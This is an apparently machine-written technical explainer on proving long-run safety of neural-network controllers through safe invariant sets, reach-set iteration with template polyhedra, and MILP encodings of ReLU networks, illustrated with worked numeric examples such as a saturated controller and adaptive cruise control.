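# Safe invariant sets for neural-network controllers, and what they show about behaviour beyond the training episodes

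## What is a safe invariant set, and why do training episodes leave long-run safety open?

A safe invariant set is a region of a machine's possible states that includes every state the machine may start from and excludes every state that counts as a failure. From any state in the region, the next state is also in the region. If such a region exists, the machine is safe for as long as it runs. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed its uses there, which already ranged from control under constraints to robustness analysis and optimisation. The idea now also matters for neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because engineers train and test them on runs of limited length, while the car or robot they steer may run indefinitely.

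### The closed loop

The system under control is the plant: a car, a robot arm, or a simulation of one. Its state x is the list of numbers that its equations need, such as positions and velocities. The controller, or policy, written π, is the trained network, which maps what it observes to an action. A policy is memoryless if its action depends only on the current observation. When a memoryless policy observes the whole state, plant and policy together form a single dynamical system, the closed loop:

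xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

Here f stands for the plant's equations and t counts time steps. Gusts, friction and modelling errors enter as a disturbance wₜ added to the right-hand side. Usually we don't know wₜ in advance, only a set W that contains it.

The safety requirement defines a set B of bad states. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses adaptive cruise control as an example. One car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and every tenth of a second the network either brakes or accelerates the following car. A state is bad if the gap between the cars is zero or less. A network that always brakes is trivially safe, so a useful one must also keep the following car close to the lead car.

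The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from any starting state, under any permitted sequence of disturbances, ever enters B. One finite run that ends in B shows that the loop is unsafe, but no number of finite runs can prove it safe, because a trajectory could still enter B after the run stops.

### Training in capped episodes

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The training program lets the current network run the plant, collects a numerical reward at each step, adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and begins again from a new starting state. Each run is called an episode. It ends when the plant fails or after a fixed number of steps, the episode cap, whichever comes first. Episodes are usually capped because many short runs from different starting states supply more varied experience than one long run (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues,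 *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). The caps are short in physical time. Bacci and colleagues capped their cruise-control episodes at 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds of driving. For the cart-pole task, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, they allowed 8,000 steps, or 160 seconds at the coarser of the two time steps they used.

Training maximises the return, a sum of rewards R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Under a cap of T steps, the sum may stop at step T. An action that earns a reward at step T and wrecks the machine at step T + 1 then raises the return with no penalty for the damage. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state toy problem, in which a jump earns a reward of 1 but leads into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. Under a cap, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump.

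The same behaviour appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a cap of 300 steps and the remaining time as an extra input, the trained policy threw the robot forward just before the end to gain distance. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The problem disappeared when the training program added an estimate of the reward still to come from the last state, instead of treating the cut-off as a real ending. A policy trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours. The length of the cap alone therefore determines little about what happens after it. But a million steps is still a finite test, so it doesn't show that the robot would never fall.

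Discounting weakens the signal further. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same artificial horizon and proposes letting training runs continue past the nominal cap until the neglected remainder of the return is small. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, its formula gives about 460 extra steps to bring that remainder below 1, compared with a maximum return of 100. This corrects the estimate of the return but gives training little reason to prevent late failures, because a crash that forfeits all reward from 1,000 steps ahead lowers the discounted return by at most about 0.004.

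Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that finite experiments, however many, can reveal failures but cannot establish that a system will stay in a safe region forever. A system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next, and Kim says robotics demonstrations often rest on ten to a hundred.

### Three conditions and a short proof

Write X₀ for the set of starting states and F(x) for f(x, π(x)), the state one undisturbed step after x. A set I is a safe invariant set if it meets three conditions:

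1. Every starting state lies in I (X₀ ⊆ I).
2. No bad state lies in I (I ∩ B = ∅).
3. One step never leads out of I: for every x in I and every w in W, the state F(x) + w is in I.

These conditions guarantee safety for all time, by induction on t. For any trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the closed loop, x₀ is in I by condition 1. If xₜ is in I, then xₜ₊₁ is also in I by condition 3, whatever the disturbance. So every state of the trajectory is in I, and by condition 2 none is bad.

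Song, Wang and Yang (2026) give essentially this argument in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, for a regulator who must decide whether to approve a vendor's finished controller. They treat the closed loop as one function S and write the one-step condition as S(X) ⊆ X. Computer scientists use sets that meet this condition to prove that a program never reaches an error, and call them inductive invariants, as Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) point out in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*.

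Only the third condition is difficult to meet. Without it, the set of all states that are not bad would qualify whenever no start is bad, and the "proof" would be worthless. Condition 3 reduces a question about an endless run to a question about a single step, but that step must be checked from every state in I, of which there are usually infinitely many.

### A controller that fails late

A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show the whole problem. Let

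x⁺ = 1.2x + u,

where x⁺ is the next state and u the controller's action. With u = 0 the state grows by a fifth at each step. The controller pushes back with u = −sat(x), where sat(x) equals x between −1 and 1, stays at 1 above that range and at −1 below it. This models an actuator of limited strength. A ReLU network, whose units output max(0, input), needs only two units to compute it exactly:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

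For x above 1, the right-hand side is (x + 1) − (x − 1) − 1 = 1. Between −1 and 1, only the first unit is active, so the result is x. Below −1, both units output zero, so the result is −1. Let the bad states be those with |x| ≥ 10.

Between −1 and 1 the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.2x, which shrinks the state fast. Above 1 it is x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, and below −1 it is x⁺ = 1.2x + 1. This function increases everywhere, so the end points of an interval determine where the whole interval goes. Since 1.2 · 4 − 1 = 3.8, and the function is symmetric, one step takes [−4, 4] into [−3.8, 3.8]. If the machine always starts in [−4, 4], that interval is a safe invariant set.

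At x = 5 the controller's push cancels the growth, because 1.2 · 5 − 1 = 5. This equilibrium is unstable. From 5 + e the next state is 5 + 1.2e, so any small distance from 5 grows by 20% per step. A state that starts at 5.01 follows 5 + 0.01 · 1.2ᵗ, while one that starts at 4.99 falls away from 5 and ends at zero.

| Step | Start at 4.99 | Start at 5.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 4.94 | 5.06 |
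| 20 | 4.62 | 5.38 |
| 30 | 2.63 | 7.37 |
| 34 | 0.18 | 9.92 |
| 35 | 0.04 | 10.91 (bad) |

Suppose training caps episodes at 30 steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step without failure. Episodes from both starts get the full reward of 30. No start between −5.02 and 5.02 fails within 30 steps, so a policy trained on that range would get the full reward in every episode. Yet about one in 250 starts in that range leads to a bad state if the run continues past the cap.

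A longer cap would reveal the failures in this particular plant. Each tenfold reduction of the initial distance from 5 delays the failure by only about 13 steps, so with a cap of 1,000 steps, any start that fails after the cap would be too close to 5 for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish the two. But that depends on how fast the plant diverges. If 1.2 is replaced by 1.001 and the bad states begin at 2,000, the unstable equilibrium moves to 1,000. A start at 1,001 then reaches only about 1,002.7 after 1,000 steps and does not become bad until step 6,912.

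### The same example with a disturbance

Now add a disturbance w of size at most d, so that x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(x) + w. Blanchini and Miani (2015), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, call a set robustly positively invariant if the state stays in it under every permitted disturbance; "positive" (or "forward") only signals that the property concerns the future. Consider an interval [−r, r] with r of at least 1. The worst case at the upper end is a disturbance of +d, and the next state must not exceed r:

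1.2r − 1 + d ≤ r, that is, r ≤ 5(1 − d)

The lower end gives the same bound by symmetry, so the largest robustly invariant interval has half-width 5(1 − d). No other choice of safe set improves on this, because from any start above 5(1 − d), a constant disturbance of +d multiplies the distance to that point by 1.2 at every step until the state is bad. The formula holds up to d = 0.8, where the half-width is 1. Above that, the disturbance is too strong for the controller and no bounded interval is invariant.

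At d = 0.1 the half-width falls from 5 to 4.5. A start at 4.6 returns to zero if nothing disturbs it, but under a constant push of 0.1 it becomes bad at step 22. That is within the cap of 30, but the failure would still be unlikely to occur in training, because it needs a long run of pushes in one direction and random disturbances mostly cancel. The usual set-up allows this gap between training and safety. Bacci and colleagues, for instance, draw disturbances from a probability distribution during training but define safety over every sequence the disturbance set allows.

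### Controlled invariance, reach sets and convergence

Three neighbouring notions are easy to mistake for an invariant set of a given controller.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a controlled invariant set in discrete time as a set S where, for every state x in S, some permitted input u keeps the next state in S. Equivalently, S lies inside its own one-step predecessor, the set of states from which some input leads into S. The union of all such sets is the maximal controlled invariant set. It depends on what the plant and its actuators make possible, and the set that a particular network keeps invariant may be much smaller. In the example, with bad states excluded and inputs limited to |u| ≤ 1, the maximal controlled invariant set is [−5, 5], and the saturated controller happens to keep all of it invariant.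 If the network's output is halved, so that u = −0.5 sat(x), the unstable equilibrium moves in to 2.5. The interval [−4, 4] is still controlled invariant because stronger inputs remain available, but this controller does not use them, and from a start at 4 the state is bad at step 9.

Kim uses the notion to show why "not bad at the moment" is too weak a standard. Suppose a vehicle is at distance p from a wall, with velocity v and acceleration limited to a. Every state with p ≥ 0 is collision-free at that instant, but a vehicle moving towards the wall can stop in time only if p ≥ v²/(2a). At 4 metres per second with a limit of 1 metre per second squared, stopping takes 8 metres. If the vehicle is any closer, no controller, trained or otherwise, can prevent a crash. A safe invariant set must therefore exclude the states from which a crash is unavoidable, as well as the bad states themselves.

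The reach set is the set of states that the closed loop visits from the starting states. In the example, a single start at 4 gives the points 4, 3.8, 3.56, 3.272 and so on towards zero, while the interval [−4, 4] contains many states that this trajectory never visits. The reach set is invariant, since whatever follows a reachable state is reachable, and it lies inside every other invariant set that contains the starting states. So a safe invariant set exists whenever the closed loop is safe. For most networks, however, nobody can describe the exact reach set, so verifiers work with an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. When they compute this over-approximation step by step, the errors accumulate, which is why, according to *Vancomycert* (2026), tools of this kind give guarantees only over finite horizons. Much current work states its problem over a finite horizon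 from the outset. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines a neural feedback system to include a number of steps T, a goal set and the unsafe states for each step from 0 to T, so a proof in that form covers nothing after step T.

Convergence to a target is a separate property from both invariance and safety. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) defines an attracting set as an invariant set with a region of attraction, a larger region from which every trajectory eventually gets arbitrarily close to the set and stays that close. A set can be invariant even if some trajectories in it never converge to the target. In the undisturbed example, [−5, 5] is invariant, but a state that starts at exactly 5 stays there instead of moving towards zero. A trajectory can also converge without being safe. If the states between 2 and 3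 were bad, a trajectory starting at 4 would still end at zero, but it would pass through 2.93 on the way. With a disturbance, the state may not settle at zero. For d up to 0.8, the interval around zero with half-width 1.25d replaces the resting point, because it is the smallest interval around zero that the disturbance cannot push the state out of.

### Continuous time

Many plants move continuously, and their equations give a velocity, ẋ = f(x), with the controller already included in f. There is then no next state to check. A theorem that Nagumo published in 1942, and that several mathematicians later rediscovered, supplies a substitute. A closed set is invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, the velocity points into the set or along its edge. For a set of the form {x : g(x) ≤ 0}, where g is smooth and its gradient ∇g is nonzero on the boundary, Ghorbal and Sogokon give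 the condition as

∇g(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 whenever g(x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which g changes along the motion, so the condition means that g cannot be increasing when the state is at the edge. The continuous counterpart of the saturated example is ẋ = 0.2x − sat(x). For the interval [−4, 4], take g(x) = x² − 16. At x = 4 the velocity is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the gradient is 8, so their product is −1.6. The product is also −1.6 at x = −4, so the interval is invariant.

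The gradient test assumes a smooth edge, so it doesn't cover sets with corners. Blanchini and Miani state the theorem for general closed sets using the tangent cone. The tangent cone at x contains the directions z for which the distance from x + τz to the set becomes negligible compared with τ as the step τ shrinks to zero. The velocity at x must belong to this cone. For a box, this means checking each face, and Harapanahalli and colleagues use this check to certify invariant boxes for neural-network controllers.

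The theorem also assumes that each starting state has only one possible future. Blanchini and Miani give ẋ = √x as an example where this fails. The velocity at zero is zero, so the set {0} passes the test, but while one solution stays at zero forever, others stay there for any length of time and then leave. A ReLU network with a continuous output avoids this problem if the plant's equations are equally well behaved. A network that switches between a few discrete actions, like the one in the cruise-control example, makes the velocity jump, so the theorem no longer applies as it stands.

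A boundary test of this sort does not work in general in discrete time, because a state can jump over the edge without touching it. For example, the rule x⁺ = 3(1 − x²) on the interval [−1, 1] sends both end points to 0 but sends the midpoint to 3, outside the interval. Blanchini and Miani prove an exception for linear systems (and some close relatives) when the set is convex, bounded and has the origin in its interior. The test also worked in the saturated example, because the closed loop there is an increasing function. A system with a network controller usually has neither advantage, so the one-step condition has to hold at every state in the set, not only at the edge.

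## How can a computation that stops prove safety for all time?

Checking the one-step condition requires a candidate set, and for a trained network it is rarely obvious which set to try. Bacci and colleagues build the candidate outward from the starting states. Their program computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in after one step, then a set for two steps, and so on.

Other tools for neural-network controllers also repeat a one-step over-approximation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on applying a network verifier to control problems, does this and suggests using the resulting sets for safety checks over a finite horizon. Bacci and colleagues also compare the newest set with the earlier ones after each step. If it contains no new states, the computation can stop, and its result also holds for every later step.

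### The stopping rule and why it is sound

Starting from X₀, the set of starting states, the program computes

Xₜ₊₁ = post(Xₜ)

The post operator has to meet one requirement: post(Xₜ) must contain every state that the closed loop can reach in one step from Xₜ, under every permitted disturbance. It may contain other states as well. After each step k, the program checks two conditions:

- Safety: none of the sets X₀, …, Xₖ contains a bad state.
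- Closure: Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁.

If both hold, the program stops and reports that the system is safe. If one of the sets contains a bad state, it stops without a verdict, because the over-approximation may have added that state even though no trajectory reaches it. If the sets contain no bad states but keep growing, the program continues, possibly forever. It never reports that a system is unsafe, since only an actual trajectory into a bad state would show that.

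If the program answers "safe", the system is safe for all time. To prove this, suppose the program stops at step k with both conditions met, and let U = X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁. Any state x in U belongs to some Xᵢ with i ≤ k − 1, so every possible next state belongs to Xᵢ₊₁. If i + 1 ≤ k − 1, then Xᵢ₊₁ is part of U. If i + 1 = k, the next state is in Xₖ, which lies inside U by the closure condition. So one step never leads out of U. Since U also contains X₀ and no bad state, it is a safe invariant set.

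Computer scientists call the stopping point a fixpoint. The computation can reach one even if the machine never comes to rest. For example, it can reach a fixpoint for a ball that bounces forever, as long as each new bounce stays among heights and speeds that the earlier sets already contain.

### Exact sets may never close

The saturated controller from the previous section shows why a more accurate computation is not always better. Its closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(x), and the bad states have |x| ≥ 10. The machine can start anywhere in X₀ = [3, 4]. As before, following the two end points is enough. The table compares the exact sets with sets whose lower ends are rounded down, and upper ends rounded up, to multiples of 0.1.

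| Step | Exact set (to three decimals) | Rounded outward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [3, 4] | [3, 4] |
| 1 | [2.6, 3.8] | [2.6, 3.8] |
| 2 | [2.12, 3.56] | [2.1, 3.6] |
| 3 | [1.544, 3.272] | [1.5, 3.4] |
| 4 | [0.853, 2.926] | [0.8, 3.1] |
| 5 | [0.171, 2.512] | [0.1, 2.8] |
| 6 | [0.034, 2.014] | [0, 2.4] |
| 7 | [0.007, 1.417] | [0, 1.9] |

From step 5 on, the exact lower end shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step but never reaches zero. Each exact set therefore contains states smaller than any before, and the closure condition never holds. The lower end of the rounded sets reaches zero at step 6. The rounded set at step 7 then lies inside the one at step 6, so the computation stops with k = 7. The union is [0, 4], which one step maps into [0, 3.8]. No trajectory from [3, 4] ever reaches exactly zero, but the sets must include zero for the closure condition to hold.

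Too much rounding also makes the proof fail, for a different reason. With ends rounded outward to multiples of 3, the sets are [3, 4], [0, 6], [0, 9] and [0, 12]. The last set contains bad states, so the program stops without deciding whether the system is safe, although it is. A useful over-approximation must be coarse enough that the sets eventually stop adding new states, but tight enough to exclude the bad ones.

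The same difficulty arose in program analysis long before neural-network controllers. Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna, in *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming* (2005), give two reasons why exact propagation fails. The sequence may not converge in finitely many steps, and even if it does, there may be no algorithm that can detect this. The standard remedy, abstract interpretation, is to do the whole computation with a simpler family of sets, for which an algorithm can always decide whether one set contains another.

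### Template polyhedra

In the example, the useful coarseness came from rounding. With several state variables, the coarseness comes mainly from the shape of the sets. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proposed template polyhedra, which are flat-sided regions whose faces may point only in directions fixed in advance. The list of directions is called the template.

To enclose a set P, the program takes each direction δ in the template and finds how far P extends that way:

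ρ(δ) = the largest value of ⟨δ, x⟩ over all x in P

Here ⟨δ, x⟩ is the dot product, a weighted sum of the state variables. The template polyhedron of P is the set of all states x with ⟨δ, x⟩ ≤ ρ(δ) for every δ in the template. It is the smallest region of the permitted shape that contains P. In one dimension, the directions +1 and −1 give an interval. In n dimensions, a rectangle needs 2n directions, two for each variable, to bound it above and below. An octagon also bounds the sum and the difference of every pair of variables, for a total of 2n² directions.

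Two polyhedra with the same template are easy to compare. If each list of bounds is as tight as possible, one polyhedron lies inside the other exactly when none of its bounds is larger than the other's bound in the same direction. The program may also leave out directions, in which case the polyhedron extends to infinity there.

A rotation shows how much the template matters. In this example, each step turns the plane by 45 degrees about the origin, and X₀ is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright rectangle around it has half-width √2. The next step turns that rectangle, so its enclosure has half-width 2. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the rectangle has half-width 16, and it keeps growing until it meets any bad states there are. Octagons can represent both the upright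 and tilted squares exactly, so with them the set at step 2 equals X₀ and the computation can stop.

Sometimes no invariant rectangle can prove a system safe. *Template Polyhedra and Bilinear Optimization* (Gronski, Ben Sassi and colleagues) gives an example with two variables that both start between −1 and 1. While both are between −8 and 8, each step replaces x₁ by 0.92x₁ + 0.18x₂ and x₂ by 0.18x₁ + 0.92x₂; outside that range, both variables stay the same. The task is to prove that x₂ − x₁ never reaches 2.1. The smallest invariant rectangle extends from −8.8 to 8.8 in both variables, so it contains states where the difference is as large as 17.6. But each update multiplies the difference by 0.92 − 0.18 = 0.74, so it can never exceed its starting maximum of 2. A template that includes the direction x₂ − x₁ can prove this directly.

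### One step as an optimisation problem

The remaining step is to compute ρ(δ) when the loop includes a neural network. Bacci and colleagues assume that the network has one output for each of a finite list of actions, such as braking and accelerating, and selects the action with the largest output. The plant may also follow different equations in different regions, as with a ball that either flies or bounces.

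The program handles every case separately. Each Xₜ is a finite union of polyhedra. For each polyhedron Q in that union, each action a and each piece fⱼ of the plant's equations, it solves one optimisation problem per direction δ:

maximise ⟨δ, p⟩ subject to

- x ∈ Q, and x lies in the region where fⱼ applies;
- y = g(x) + d, with d ∈ D;
- the network picks action a when it observes y;
- p = fⱼ(x, a) + w, with w ∈ W.

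Here x is the current state, p is the state one step later, g gives the part of the state that the network observes, and d is sensor noise from a known set D. The solver maximises over x, d and w, so the maximum covers every combination that the model allows. The maxima for all directions define one template polyhedron, and post(Xₜ) is the union of the polyhedra from all the cases. If the network never picks action a anywhere in Q, the constraints have no solution and that case adds no polyhedron to the union.

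When the plant's equations are linear and Q, D and W are polyhedra, every constraint except the network constraint is a set of linear equations and inequalities. The network constraint requires two further encodings.

For the choice of action, let oⱼ be the output for action j. The network picks a if

oⱼ − oₐ ≤ 0 for every action j.

The inequality is not strict, so a state where two outputs tie counts under both actions. The result is therefore valid however the real controller breaks ties.

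Each ReLU unit takes a weighted sum v of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z = max(0, v). This function has a kink at zero, which linear constraints alone cannot express. The big-M encoding adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

0 ≤ z − v ≤ M·s

0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first line forces z = v and the second requires v to be between 0 and M, so the unit is on. If s = 1, the second line forces z = 0 and the first requires v to be between −M and 0, so the unit is off. The constraints describe the ReLU function exactly, as long as v stays between −M and M. Because some variables must be whole numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

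The fifth step of the saturated example shows the encoding at work. That controller outputs a number instead of choosing from a list, so the split by action disappears and the output enters the plant's equation directly. Its two units have v₁ = x + 1 and v₂ = x − 1, and the next state is

p = 1.2x − (z₁ − z₂ − 1).

On X₄ = [0.8, 3.1], v₁ lies between 1.8 and 4.1, so the first unit is always on, z₁ = x + 1, and the next state simplifies to p = 0.2x + z₂. The second unit may be on or off, because v₂ ranges from −0.2 to 2.1. If it is on, x is at least 1 and p ranges from 0.2 to 2.72. If it is off, x is at most 1 and p ranges from 0.16 to 0.2. The solver therefore returns 0.16 and 2.72 as the minimum and maximum of p, which round outward to the table's 0.1 and 2.8.

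### The constant M

The choice of M affects both soundness and speed. In the first step of the example, x goes up to 4, so v₁ goes up to 5 and M must be at least 5. With M = 4.5, the constraints would exclude every x above 3.5, and the solver would report 3.2 as the upper end of X₁, although the machine can reach 3.8. An M that is too small removes real states from the analysis without warning, so a "safe" verdict no longer proves that the system is safe.

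Bacci (2021) gives the method in more detail in the thesis *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Bacci writes that M can come from bounds on what is reachable or can be "found empirically". Only the bounds provide a guarantee.

Such bounds exist only if the template limits everything that the network observes. It does so for cruise control, but in the cart-pole task the network also observes the cart's position and velocity, which the template leaves unlimited. If a unit gives either of them a non-zero weight, its v can be arbitrarily large and no finite M is valid. Bacci and colleagues write that M does not bound the system's states, but with the encoding as published, a finite M would limit the positions and velocities that the cart-pole analysis covers. The proof would then need a separate argument that the cart stays within those limits.

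A very large M avoids wrong answers but slows the solver. MILP solvers usually start by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier and gives an optimistic bound. They then fix the integer variables one at a time and discard every branch whose bound cannot beat the best solution so far. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the quality of these bounds depends heavily on the big-M coefficients, and that poor bounds often slow convergence.

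*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) replaces the single constant with separate lower and upper limits for each unit. If the limits show that a unit is always on or always off, as with the first unit above, it needs no variable s. In a test on an image classifier, computing limits only for the inputs in question, instead of for all valid images, gave narrower limits and cut the mean time for solving the main problem from 56 seconds to 0.08. Reach-set computations could benefit in the same way, because each polyhedron usually covers a small part of the state space.

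In the worst case, the running time is still exponential. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that exactly verifying even a single decision of a ReLU network is NP-hard. The cruise-control networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, so a single MILP can contain 128 variables that must be 0 or 1. With two actions and eight directions, each polyhedron requires 16 such problems. Each polyhedron can also produce two successors, one for braking and one for accelerating, so the number of polyhedra could double at every step. In practice it grows more slowly because many cases have no solution, and because the program needs no successors for a polyhedron that lies inside earlier ones.

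### Where precision is lost

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, distinguish two sources of error in such computations: propagation error, which comes from replacing the network or the plant with something simpler, and shape mismatch, which occurs when the permitted shapes do not fit the true set.

For a plant with linear equations, the method of Bacci and colleagues has no propagation error, because every ρ(δ) is exact if M is valid and the solver finds the true optimum. For nonlinear equations, the program encloses the equations in tables of intervals, which adds error. In the linear case, precision is lost because the template polyhedron fills in dents and holes in the set of next states. These can arise because the boundary between braking and accelerating may bend at every kink of the network,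 so the region of Q where the network brakes can itself have dents and holes, which carry over to the next states.

The states added in this way count as reachable in the next step, where they produce further states that no trajectory visits. This build-up, called the wrapping effect, inflated the rectangles in the rotation example. Because a union of many small polyhedra can follow an irregular set more closely than one large polyhedron, the split by action reduces the effect, but doesn't remove it. The remaining excess can help or hinder a computation that needs to close, depending on the directions in which the sets grow.

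### Three templates for cruise control

Bacci and colleagues show this with one network for adaptive cruise control, trained to keep a safety distance of 10 metres. The state has six variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each of the two cars. They analysed the same network with three templates.

| Template | Directions | What it bounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 12 | Each variable separately | The sets reach a gap of zero, so there is no verdict |
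| Octagon | 72 | Each variable, and the sum and difference of every pair | The sets avoid a crash but never close |
| Custom | 8 | The gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration | Safe and closed |

Rectangles fail because safety depends on the gap between the cars, and a rectangle bounds only their two positions. Suppose the lead car is anywhere between 100 and 120 metres along the road and the other car is always 20 metres behind it. The smallest rectangle around these states also contains the state where both cars are at 100 metres, which counts as a crash.

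Octagons bound the gap directly, since it is the difference of two variables. But they also bound the lead car's position, and that car advances 2.8 metres at every step. Each new set therefore extends 2.8 metres further along the road than any earlier set, so the closure condition can never hold. More computing time would not help, because the exact reach set moves along the road in the same way.

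The octagon's 72 directions include all eight in the custom template, so at each step the octagons are at least as tight as the custom polyhedra. The custom template succeeds because it leaves out the other 64 directions, including every one that bounds absolute position. Its polyhedra extend without limit along the road, so a state 10 kilometres further on is already in an earlier set if its gap and speeds are within that set's bounds.

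Leaving out position does no harm because nothing relevant to safety depends on it. The next gap depends on the current gap and the difference in speed. The next difference in speed depends on the current one and the following car's acceleration. The acceleration depends on the network's action, which depends on the observed gap and the following car's speed. That speed is the lead car's speed minus the difference. These are the four quantities that the custom template bounds, each from above and below.

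### Who chooses the directions

The 2021 method doesn't find such a template by itself. A person has to design it, and Bacci and colleagues supply one with each plant model. Because post over-approximates the next states for any template, a bad choice leads to no verdict or an endless computation, but never to a false "safe". In the experiments, a single template per plant was enough to verify several differently trained agents.

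Some of the directions can be chosen automatically. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take directions from the starting conditions, the conditions that switch between pieces of a program, and the property to be proved. They then add "support vectors". For a direction a and a linear update x⁺ = Ax + b, the support vector is Aᵀa, the combination of current variables that determines the next value of ⟨a, x⟩. The same backward reasoning leads from the gap to the difference in speed. But their rule covers only linear updates, and in a closed loop the last step of this reasoning goes through the network.

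They can also force the computation to stop with a form of widening. The program counts how often each bound changes and removes that bound's direction once the count passes a limit. In a small example with two variables and 12 directions, a limit of three changes left three bounds, which formed an invariant. For cruise control, this rule would soon remove the bounds on position. But a limit this low would probably also remove the lower bound on the gap, because that bound falls at every step while the following car is still catching up. Gronski and colleagues write that widening in practice loses an unacceptable amount of precision, which other techniques then have to recover.

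Other methods choose directions to make the sets tight. Entesari and Fazlyab derive new directions automatically from the network's weights at each step. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also maximises over a set of directions, to enclose the reach set of a simulated quadrotor for 10 steps, or one second of flight. Both compute sets for a finite horizon, where a tighter set is always better. Entesari and Fazlyab also require every polyhedron to be bounded. In the cruise-control model, a bounded polyhedron has to limit the cars' positions, so even a perfectly tight sequence of such sets would move along the road with the cars and never close.

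## How are invariants certified when the plant is linear or piecewise linear?

The computation in the previous section grows a set outward from the starting states and may never finish. An engineer who can propose a set only has to check that it is invariant. For a linear or piecewise-linear plant controlled by a ReLU network, this can be checked exactly by solving a finite number of optimisation problems.

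### Why the closed loop is piecewise affine

A function is affine if it is a linear function plus a constant. It is piecewise affine if the state space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions with one affine function in each. A ReLU network is piecewise affine. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every layer only takes weighted sums, so the output has the form Kx + k, where x is the state. The states that produce this pattern satisfy linear inequalities, so they form one flat-sided region.

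If the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu and the network computes u = Kx + k in a region, the closed loop there is x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Bk. If the plant is itself piecewise linear, its regions subdivide those of the network, and the closed loop is still piecewise affine.

This form helps because a linear function on a polytope (a bounded flat-sided region) takes its largest value at a corner, so a claim about infinitely many states reduces to finitely many comparisons. The difficulty is the number of regions, since n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 units. Far fewer occur when the plant has few variables. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, found that a network with 256 hidden units divided a square into 1,002 regions.

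### Checking a proposed polytope face by face

Write the candidate as I = {x : Hx ≤ h}, where each row Hᵢ describes one face. One step never leads out of I exactly when, for every face i,

the largest value of Hᵢ(Ax + Bπ(x)) over all x in I is at most hᵢ.

*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) computes each of these maxima with one MILP, using the big-M encoding of the ReLU units. A polytope with ten faces therefore requires solving ten MILPs. A disturbance w adds the largest value of Hᵢw to the left-hand side.

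A second variable makes the saturated example two-dimensional. Let q be a push on the machine that dies away:

x⁺ = 1.2x + q − sat(x)

q⁺ = 0.2q

The machine starts with x between −4 and 4 and q between −0.5 and 0.5, and the bad states have |x| ≥ 10. The box of starting states is not invariant, because from x = 4 and q = 0.5 the next x is 4.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.3, which is outside the box. Widening the box doesn't help. A box with upper limit x = r is invariant only if 1.2r + 0.5 − 1 ≤ r, so r can be at most 2.5, but the starting states reach x = 4.

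A slanted face solves the problem. Take the polytope with |q| ≤ 0.5 and |x + q| ≤ 4.5. It contains every start, and |x| is at most 5 in it, so it contains no bad state. For the face x + q ≤ 4.5, the quantity to maximise is

x⁺ + q⁺ = 1.2(x + q) − sat(x).

| ReLU units | States | Largest x⁺ + q⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | x ≥ 1 | 1.2 · 4.5 − 1 = 4.4 |
| One on | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.2 · 1 + 1.2 · 0.5 = 0.8 |
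| Both off | x ≤ −1 | 1.2 · (−0.5) + 1 = 0.4 |

The maximum is 4.4, so the face passes. The opposite face passes by symmetry, and the two faces that limit q pass because q shrinks. Together, these four checks prove safety for all time. Because of the 0.1 margin, the set stays invariant even if a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on x at every step.

An MILP solver would find the value 4.4 without checking every pattern. Because the candidate set is bounded, the inputs of both units stay between −6 and 6, which also gives a valid M.

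On the same example, iteration with rectangles starts from the box and bounds x by 4.3 and q by 0.1 after one step, then x by 4.26 and q by 0.02 after two. The computation stops there because the rectangle for step 2 lies inside the one for step 1. The resulting invariant is a union of two rectangles, although no single rectangle would work. Iteration can therefore build an invariant from shapes that would each fail as a candidate, whereas a direct check needs a suitable shape from the start.

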